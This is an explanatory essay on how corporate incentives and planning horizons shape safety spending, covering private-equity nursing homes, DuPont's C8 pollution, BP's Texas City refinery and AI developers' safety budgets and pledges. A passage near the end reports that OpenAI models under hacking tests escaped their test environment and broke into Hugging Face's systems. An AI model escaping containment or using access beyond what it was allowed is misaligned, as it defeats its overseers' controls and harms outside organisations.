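Private-equity ownership had a very different result in US nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 homes that private-equity funds bought with other for-profit homes, using the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Its main measure was death during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

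Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a patient's risk of death by 11%. About one in six patients in the sample died within the period, so this is roughly 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. A simple comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2% after a buyout, because the homes had begun to admit healthier patients. The researchers corrected for this by using how far patients lived from a private-equity home, since patients tend to choose a home nearby and distance has little to do with how ill they are. This method doesn't fully deal with the possibility that funds chose homes that were going to get worse anyway, though the homes showed no such trend before the buyouts.

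Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients, so the extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. Interest payments more than tripled.

The planning horizon of private-equity funds is unlikely to explain why workers became safer and patients did not, because funds typically hold a company for three to seven years whatever its industry. The industries differ more in who pays for the harm. An injured warehouse worker costs the employer money through insurance premiums, lost working time and sometimes fines. A fund can also gain from a better safety record when it sells. The bought-out firms whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

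A patient's death costs a nursing home relatively little. Government programmes provide about 75% of the average home's revenue, and the daily rates they paid did not depend on the quality of care. Families struggle to judge that quality, and earlier research found that published ratings have little or no effect on which homes people choose. It is also hard to tell whether an extra nursing assistant would have prevented a frail patient's death. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the study, told Quartz that "the incentive structure is misaligned" (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*).

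Warehouses and nursing homes differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but evidence from within the nursing-home industry supports it. Ratings of care fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private-equity ownership increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong local competition and reduced it where they did not. Private-equity owners seem to provide better care when customers can go elsewhere.

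### From months to decades

Injuries at work are a weak guide to harm that is decades away, because they can happen within months after a firm cuts training or speeds up work, and the employer bears part of the cost. Most come from falls, overexertion and contact with objects. If each injury costs the firm $99,000 now, the same cost in 30 years has a present value of about $13,000 at a 7% discount rate.

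The restraints that seem to protect workers are weaker or missing for people outside the company. A union bargains for its current members, and workers' compensation covers employees but not people who live near the plant. Earnings pressure seems to affect outsiders too. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues in which US firms released 15% more toxic material when they just met or beat earnings forecasts.

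For these reasons, the injury studies probably understate how badly firms neglect long-payoff safety work. They may also overstate how much of that neglect comes from short-termism. A firm that expects never to pay for a distant harm has little reason to prevent it even in a good quarter, so it may have little safety spending to cut in a bad one.

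## Two industrial cases, DuPont's C8 and BP's Texas City refinery

Internal company papers sometimes record what managers knew and what alternatives they turned down, which injury logs don't. Lawsuits and accident investigations have made two large sets of these papers public, one from DuPont and one from BP. For six decades, the chemical company DuPont released the toxic chemical C8 around a plant in West Virginia, and the harm fell largely on people living nearby. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, exploded in 2005 after years of budget cuts. The explosion killed 15 people on the site and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses.

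### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which its staff called C8. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents to work out what the company knew and when. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body.

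In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the offspring of rats exposed to C8. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two were born with defects in the same places. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected local tap water, and tests found C8 in it. The heads of the company's business units met that May to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives chose to carry on, and production later more than doubled.

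DuPont estimated that replacing C8 would put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. The incinerator was far cheaper, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the present value of its cost in 1984 at $18.8 million. For society as a whole, it was clearly worth buying, since they estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, also in 1984 values, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people living near the plant.

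### The price of being caught

A firm interested only in profit would compare the cost of the incinerator with the penalties it expected to pay. Shapira and Zingales added up what DuPont had paid by 2017 and discounted it to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the rate on short-term US government debt at the time. The last column shows each payment discounted at that rate.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
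|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with local residents | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with EPA | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 individual lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

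Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. The incinerator is worth buying if the chance of being caught, multiplied by this sum, exceeds its cost:

break-even chance = $18.8 million / $100 million = 19%

If DuPont's executives thought they had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty was $10 million, and the incinerator would have cost shareholders more than it saved them. At 50%, the expected penalty was $50 million, and the incinerator would have saved them more than it cost.

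The $18.8 million corresponds to an incinerator that runs forever, discounted at a real rate of 5.6% (the nominal rate of 9.8% minus expected inflation of 4.2%). DuPont stopped using C8 in 2013, so the other rows of the next table give figures for an incinerator that closes that year.

| Assumption | Cost of incinerator | Penalties if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and Zingales | $18.8 million | about $100 million | 19% |
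| Incinerator closes in 2013 | $15 million | $97 million | 16% |
| Same, with no discounting beyond inflation | $30 million | $372 million | 8% |
| Same, with a discount rate of 13.5% | $11 million | $43 million | 25% |
| Same, at 9.8%, with every penalty 10 years earlier | $15 million | $248 million | 6% |
| Same, at 9.8%, with every penalty 10 years later | $15 million | $38 million | 40% |

The 13.5% rate was the yield on ten-year government debt when the executives met, and is arguably a better match for costs that would come decades later. Using it makes polluting look more profitable. But the decision can be explained without impatience, because even a firm that discounted only for inflation would have rejected the incinerator if it put the chance of being caught below 8%.

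The timing of the payments also explains why the paper equates a $1 billion penalty in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8% a year, $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would be worth only $46 million in 1984. DuPont paid over 40% of the money in 2005, which raises the total to about $100 million.

DuPont's bill has grown since 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two related companies, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay US water suppliers $1.185 billion over C8 and similar chemicals. In 2025 the three agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years. These settlements cover much more than the West Virginia plant, but even counting them in full adds less than $40 million to the 1984 value of the penalties and lowers the break-even chance from 19% to about 14%.

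The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every penalty. DuPont had been releasing C8 since 1951, so some liability would probably have remained. If the incinerator had prevented only half the penalties, the break-even chance would double to 38%.

### Were the odds really that low?

Shapira and Zingales could not find out what chance of being caught the executives had in mind. They argue that it was probably below 19%, because four unlikely things had to happen before DuPont paid large sums:

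- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for.
- DuPont's own lawyers wrote frankly about C8 in emails, not realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The residents' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which allowed independent scientists to link C8 to six diseases.

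If the four events were independent and each had an even chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%. This understates DuPont's risk, because it counts only the sequence of events that led to these particular payments. A whistleblower, a regulator or a different lawyer might also have exposed the company. DuPont staff called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", which suggests they took the danger of lawsuits seriously.

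Better evidence comes from an amnesty that the EPA announced in 1991 for companies that had failed to report chemical risks. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Evidently, companies had often concealed risks and usually got away with it. The conclusion that polluting "may very well" have been best for shareholders is therefore plausible, though it depends on the probability of getting caught, which nobody wrote down.

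If that conclusion is right, the main failures were in liability and disclosure. The 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which DuPont had helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use from most testing unless EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. EPA relied largely on manufacturers for that evidence, and DuPont had good reason not to look for any. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

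Larger fines alone might make companies hide more. Shapira and Zingales prefer rewards for whistleblowers, a tax on secret settlements, and wider use of interest on damages for the period before judgment. If that interest ran from 1984 at DuPont's own discount rate, waiting 33 years would not reduce the penalty's present value.

Short tenure could also explain the decision. By the time the pollution became news in the early 2000s, most of DuPont's 1984 directors had retired or died. Press coverage of C8 named only one of them, and only for his part in designing the 1976 law. An executive who cared about nothing that happened after they retired would have refused the incinerator, but so would one who was acting for long-term shareholders and expected a low chance of being caught. We can't tell from the documents which kind DuPont had, and replacing one with the other might have made no difference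 to the people drinking the water.

### Cuts and warnings at Texas City

BP could expect to bear much of the cost of an explosion at its own refinery, so an externality explains less here than in DuPont's case. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments gave them false readings. The liquid escaped through a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

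The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board traced the refinery's budget cuts back to its previous owner, Amoco. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by another 25%, and Texas City came close to that target. Its capital spending on safe operation and on complying with health, safety and environmental law fell by $33 million, or 45%, in one year.

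Warnings reached senior managers from 2002 on. A study that year, shared with executives in London, reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 leaks in two years. That October, BP's London office told refinery managers that the refining business was in a financial "crisis mode" and that they should hold down spending. Later that month, a follow-up report attributed the refinery's problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending. In the same period, managers at Texas City decided not to replace vent stacks of the kind that later failed.

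In 2004 three major accidents killed three people at the refinery. After one of them, a $30 million fire, BP's investigators found that people there had learned to "justify putting off repairs to the future". Later that year, executives asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's manager argued that this was too deep and got less than half of the money restored.

BP disputed that the cuts led to the disaster, and a spokesman said its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. Some figures in the Board's report support BP. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04, and an industry comparison found that Texas City spent more than similar refineries. But much of the increase went to dealing with breakdowns. The money for planned improvements went mainly to storage tanks, docks and utilities, although the 2002 study had also found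 problems in the process units, where the explosion later happened. The refinery seems to have underspent in the past, and then to have spent more without doing enough to prevent a major accident.

### Counting the wrong injuries

BP's managers paid attention mainly to personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and other common injuries. They paid less attention to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks, which are rarer but can kill many people at once. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive visiting from BP's head office. Yet between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and similar releases rose from 399 to 607 a year.

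The bonus scheme rewarded the same kind of safety. Half of the bonus depended on keeping costs down and a tenth on safety. For 2003–04, the only safety measure was the injury rate under OSHA's recording rules, and that rate leaves out deaths. BP raised the refinery's bonuses after the year in which three people died.

A change to the bonus formula gives a rough test of whether these measures affected behaviour. The refinery kept a list of process-safety problems to fix, and until 2003 its bonuses depended partly on fixing them. The share fixed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager linked the fall to dropping this measure from the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift in effort, but two years at one refinery are weak evidence, and other things were changing too.

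Senior executives also misread the injury rate. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told investigators that they had considered stepping in at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates were improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP took falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal). A patient owner relying on the same figures could have made the same mistake.

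Managers also changed too often to see the results of their decisions. The Baker panel counted nine plant managers since 1997, about one a year. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion found that managers were judged on injuries during their own time in charge, but that putting off equipment repairs was more acceptable because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". This is the clearest evidence of short horizons in either case, although it rests on what employees believed about their managers, and no manager admitted to it.

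Whether the cuts were short-termist depends on whether they harmed BP's shareholders. Keeping the $33 million of safety-related capital spending that was cut in 1999 would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of a $1.5 billion loss by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would have, but fires, leaks and similar accidents cost the refinery $136 million in the first part of 2004 alone, about four times that cut. With losses this large, BP's shareholders would probably have gained from better maintenance even without the explosion.

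### What the records leave out

Accident investigators start with a disaster and work backwards. Their reports can establish who made which decision, when, and with what information, but not how often the same decision does no harm. Suppose 1,000 refineries cut maintenance and 10 of them later explode. Investigators will find cuts before all 10 explosions, but they won't report on the other 990 refineries. To learn whether cuts raise the risk, we would also need to know how often refineries that don't cut maintenance explode.

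The Texas City report contains part of this comparison. BP set the 25% target for its other refineries too, and one manager refused to meet it in full because it seemed unsafe. The Baker panel found that BP had failed to make process safety a core value at any of its five US refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of startups over five years without an explosion. These cases suggest that a refinery can neglect safety for years without disaster, but five refineries are too few to show how much the neglect adds to the risk.

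Hindsight also makes some warnings look more impressive than they were. Eight days before the explosion, a refinery planning document warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, so the document predicted little more than the usual rate. The 2002 study was a better warning because it identified specific faults, including overdue inspections and unreliable instruments, and some of these later contributed to the explosion. Even so, we don't know how many refineries received similar warnings and never exploded.

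Hindsight affects the DuPont case differently. A memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo omitted important findings, so the executives at the meeting may not have known everything in the company's files. DuPont did not learn that C8 causes cancer in animals until 1988, and the independent scientists did not finish linking it to the six diseases until 2012. Much of the published account also relies on a book by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, and he had reason to stress the most damaging documents.

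Missing cases bias the evidence in opposite directions for explosions and slow poisoning. An explosion is hard to hide, but nobody investigates budget cuts that end harmlessly, so accident reports make cuts look more dangerous than they are. Slow poisoning can go undiscovered, so the known cases understate how often it happens. If DuPont's chance of being caught really was below 19%, then for every company caught this way, at least four others that took the same risk may never have been found out.

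## What AI developers spend and promise on long-term safety

Lawsuits and accident investigations made DuPont's and BP's files public only after people had fallen ill or died. No comparable files on AI developers' safety spending have become public, and none of the developers publishes a safety budget that outsiders could follow from year to year. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists of published research, staff numbers, grades from outside reviewers, and what employees have told reporters.

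Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the costs of three AI developers, and none of the breakdowns has a line for safety. It used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had costs of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research and training computing and $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they joined the stock market in January 2026, and research computing made up 45% and 59% of their costs, respectively. In all three breakdowns, computing used to learn how to control future systems is counted together with computing used to make a chatbot better at coding. Investors therefore can't see the spending on safety, and in Stein's model managers cut spending that investors can't see.

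### Papers, people and grades

Published research is the easiest thing to count. Judging by the titles on the companies' research pages up to 2025, safety made up a growing share of OpenAI's publications and a shrinking share of Anthropic's, although Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. But Anthropic puts many of its papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, on a separate website. Google DeepMind's list is also an imperfect guide because it includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots. The biggest gap is that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so a company could double that research in secret without changing its published safety share.

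Staff numbers avoid this problem but raise others. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column for Bloomberg, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how AI companies divide their staff and concluded that the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Any such figure depends on who counts as safety staff, and a single total doesn't distinguish people who fix today's chatbots from people who study systems that don't exist yet. It also leaves out computing, which made up about 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025. A team of 25 with a fifth of a company's chips would be a far bigger investment than a team of 100 with hardly any.

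The broadest measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the areas. "Current harms" includes safety tests of today's models, privacy, incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

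| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies did worse on existential safety than on current harms, and the other two failed both. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. We would expect this pattern if companies neglected work that pays off late, but also if they mainly prevented harm that costs them money. People hurt by today's products can complain, leave or sue, but nobody can sue yet over a system that a company hasn't built. Families have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots.

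The grades also measure disclosure as much as effort. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies told it, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A company that did a lot of safety research without disclosing it would score badly. The reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and not every reviewer graded every area, so a D may not mean quite the same thing in every area. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position that requires no spending.

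### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which nobody knew how to do. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

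OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All six said that the team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

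One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings, which imply very different amounts of compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute for the problem in the first year | Total over four years | Share of all compute used |
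|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units | 1.3% |
| 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 2 units | 20 units | 1.3% |

The pledge covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so under any reading it would become a smaller share of the company's total compute as OpenAI grew. Under the last reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

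Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believe OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to Tech Brew, an OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

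The 1% to 2% is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, so it isn't directly comparable to 20% of an earlier total. If the company's compute had already doubled, the team was getting the equivalent of 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount, which is still less than the 5% a year it would get if the 20% were spread evenly.

OpenAI says that critics have misunderstood what it promised. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked whether it would honour its pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20% of its compute to safety-related research over several years, so the question about the actual percentage no longer applied (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief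 executive, then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

This reply is partly right. In 2023 OpenAI promised compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, not for one team, and wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute. But it described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as additional to that, so a total for all safety work would include things that the original pledge left out. A pledge that covers all safety work is also much easier to meet. In Tsoy's model, a developer has commercial reasons to fix faults that its customers notice, and it could fill much of a company-wide safety quota with work it would have done anyway.

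### Was the delay to blame?

Leike told The New Yorker that OpenAI's pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI got that benefit in 2023, when most of the cost still lay ahead. Quarterly budgeting then made the pledge easy to put off, because a team whose results might matter in 2030 had to compete every three months with products that would earn money within the year.

Ordinary discounting explains only part of the cut from 20% of compute to between 1% and 2%. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive that decade, which put the benefit at most about seven years away. At a 15% hurdle rate, a benefit in seven years keeps 38% of its value. If the compute budget shrank in the same proportion, 20% would become 7.5%. A cut to between 1% and 2% would require a discount rate of roughly 39% to 53%. Budgets don't have to match present values exactly, but OpenAI already knew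 about the delay when it chose 20%, so either something else changed or the company never meant the figure seriously.

Office politics may help explain the team's compute shortage. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, because the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. Competition with other developers would have made it harder to give up chips throughout.

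After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a different approach that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical work on making later ones safe. This could be good science, since researchers learn more from systems they can test. It also moves money towards safety work that brings benefits sooner.

OpenAI has since shown that it will pay a lot for that kind of work. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. The company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in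 *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company also brought in monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and promised not to bill customers for it.

The monitoring covers only the riskiest work, so it takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute than the 2023 pledge seemed to offer. The contrast still fits the idea that delay matters. It fits other explanations equally well, because the danger in 2026 was visible as well as close, had already hurt another company, and was in the newspapers.

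### What data centres reveal about horizons

The amount of computing power developers have promised to buy is also hard to reconcile with short planning horizons. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, according to *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about 11 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

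Companies that can plan on this scale when they expect a large private return could presumably do the same for safety. On this argument, they neglect safety work that pays off late because most of the benefit would go to other people, so longer planning horizons would not help.

These contracts are weaker evidence of corporate patience than they look. Computing power that serves customers starts earning at once, while the payments for it are spread over years, so a long lease should appeal to an impatient company. If the rent is $100 million a year for 30 years, a company that discounts at 7% treats it as a cost of $1.24 billion today, while one that discounts at 15% treats it as $657 million. Long-term safety work has the opposite timing, because it requires spending years before its benefits arrive.

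Research spending is better evidence of patience, because companies spend the money before it brings a return. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's costs were more than 11 times its revenue, and most of those costs were for research computing. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about twice its revenue. Investors were paying for models that would cover their costs later, though probably within a few years.

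Investors also check on progress well before the final payoff. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be fast for almost any other company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this a slowdown and notes that prediction markets marked the company's value down by about 4%. Large listed companies face a similar test every quarter, when analysts ask whether revenue from AI is keeping up with spending on data centres. A safety team working on a problem for 2035 has no revenue to show, so it could do worse on this test than a data centre with the same investors and the same horizon.

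The spending commitments may also make developers less patient. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Its customers, however, can cut their use quickly, and missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. A developer with such obligations loses more from each month it delays a model for further testing.

On balance, the spending shows that these companies and their investors will wait several years for a large enough private return, but it is little evidence of whether they would wait 30. If developers are right that the most dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, several years is long enough for safety work to matter, and the lack of a private return looks like a larger obstacle to funding it than the delay.

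### Anthropic as a test of corporate form

A company can try to make up for that missing return by changing its directors' duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. US companies normally answer to their shareholders, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

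The legal form mainly protects directors who already want to act on such a purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests too.

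OpenAI has the same legal form, so that form alone can't explain any difference between the two companies. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review. Anthropic's structure is more unusual. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

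| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

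The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says it created the trust to balance its goals. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or force a sale, which removes one of the pressures in Stein's model.

Anthropic and its founders still have reasons to want a high share price. Mowshowitz thinks the company will need even more computing power than it has already ordered, and if it sells shares to raise money, a higher price would bring in more. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they would have more to donate if they sold their shares at a high price.

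### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic's supporters can point to its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which lost it the contract. The company has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and it got the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, although that grade was only a C+. The Pentagon decision is the strongest evidence because it was expensive, but it concerned near-term harms, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would give up as much to prevent a harm ten years away.

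The hardest case would be a delay that makes Anthropic miss its revenue forecast. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) looked at who could insist on such a delay. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a plan to develop or release a model is safe enough. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

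Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. Few investors could qualify at a company as valuable as Anthropic.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it doesn't face the shortage of cash that seems to cause injuries at indebted firms. Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they should work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and promises to customers. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay, since it would go on selling its existing models, but it might not choose to delay.

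In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some of these companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones carry on. Tan's racing model rests on the same assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of an industry-wide slowdown or pause, but only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify.

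Competition between developers explains this retreat better than pressure from the stock market does. All four developers compete with each other, but Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time, while Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company had long been publicly traded. If quarterly targets were the main cause, the private developers should have kept their pledges longer. However, a private company that is preparing to list may start trying to please investors early.

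Critics also doubt that the prospectus deals with the right risks. Its 69,800 words of risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a warning that the abilities of Anthropic's models may advance faster than its safety measures. But a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that harms to other people appear there only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document covering the harm its products could do to everyone else, and adds that the company's reports on its public benefit describe effort more than results. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the real test will come when public benefit conflicts with profit.

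### What to look for after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether the listing has changed its conduct. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are of limited help as precedents because they are far smaller and none sells anything that its founders think could end the world. Investors' reaction is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public duties could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. A lower share price would raise Anthropic's cost of capital, which would make benefits that arrive late look slightly less valuable.

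A useful test would track the same few figures before and after the listing. The most important is the share of compute used for research on controlling future systems, counted separately from safety work on current products. The number of days between finishing a model and releasing it would also help. The test would need the same figures from rival developers, because the whole industry is changing quickly. Suppose Anthropic's share of compute for long-term safety falls from 8% to 5% over two years, while the share at a developer whose ownership has not changed falls from 6% to 4%. Two points of Anthropic's three-point fall would then look like part of an industry trend, and the listing could account for about one.

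One company is a very small sample, so the timing of any cuts would matter more than their size. If the stock market caused them, we would expect cuts in quarters when Anthropic was close to missing its forecast or its executives were about to sell shares, as in the studies of injuries and of vesting. Cuts soon after a rival's release would suggest competition. If the share of spending that went to long-term safety was tiny before the listing and stayed tiny, the most likely reason would be that most of the people who would benefit will never pay for it, which is true for private and listed companies alike.

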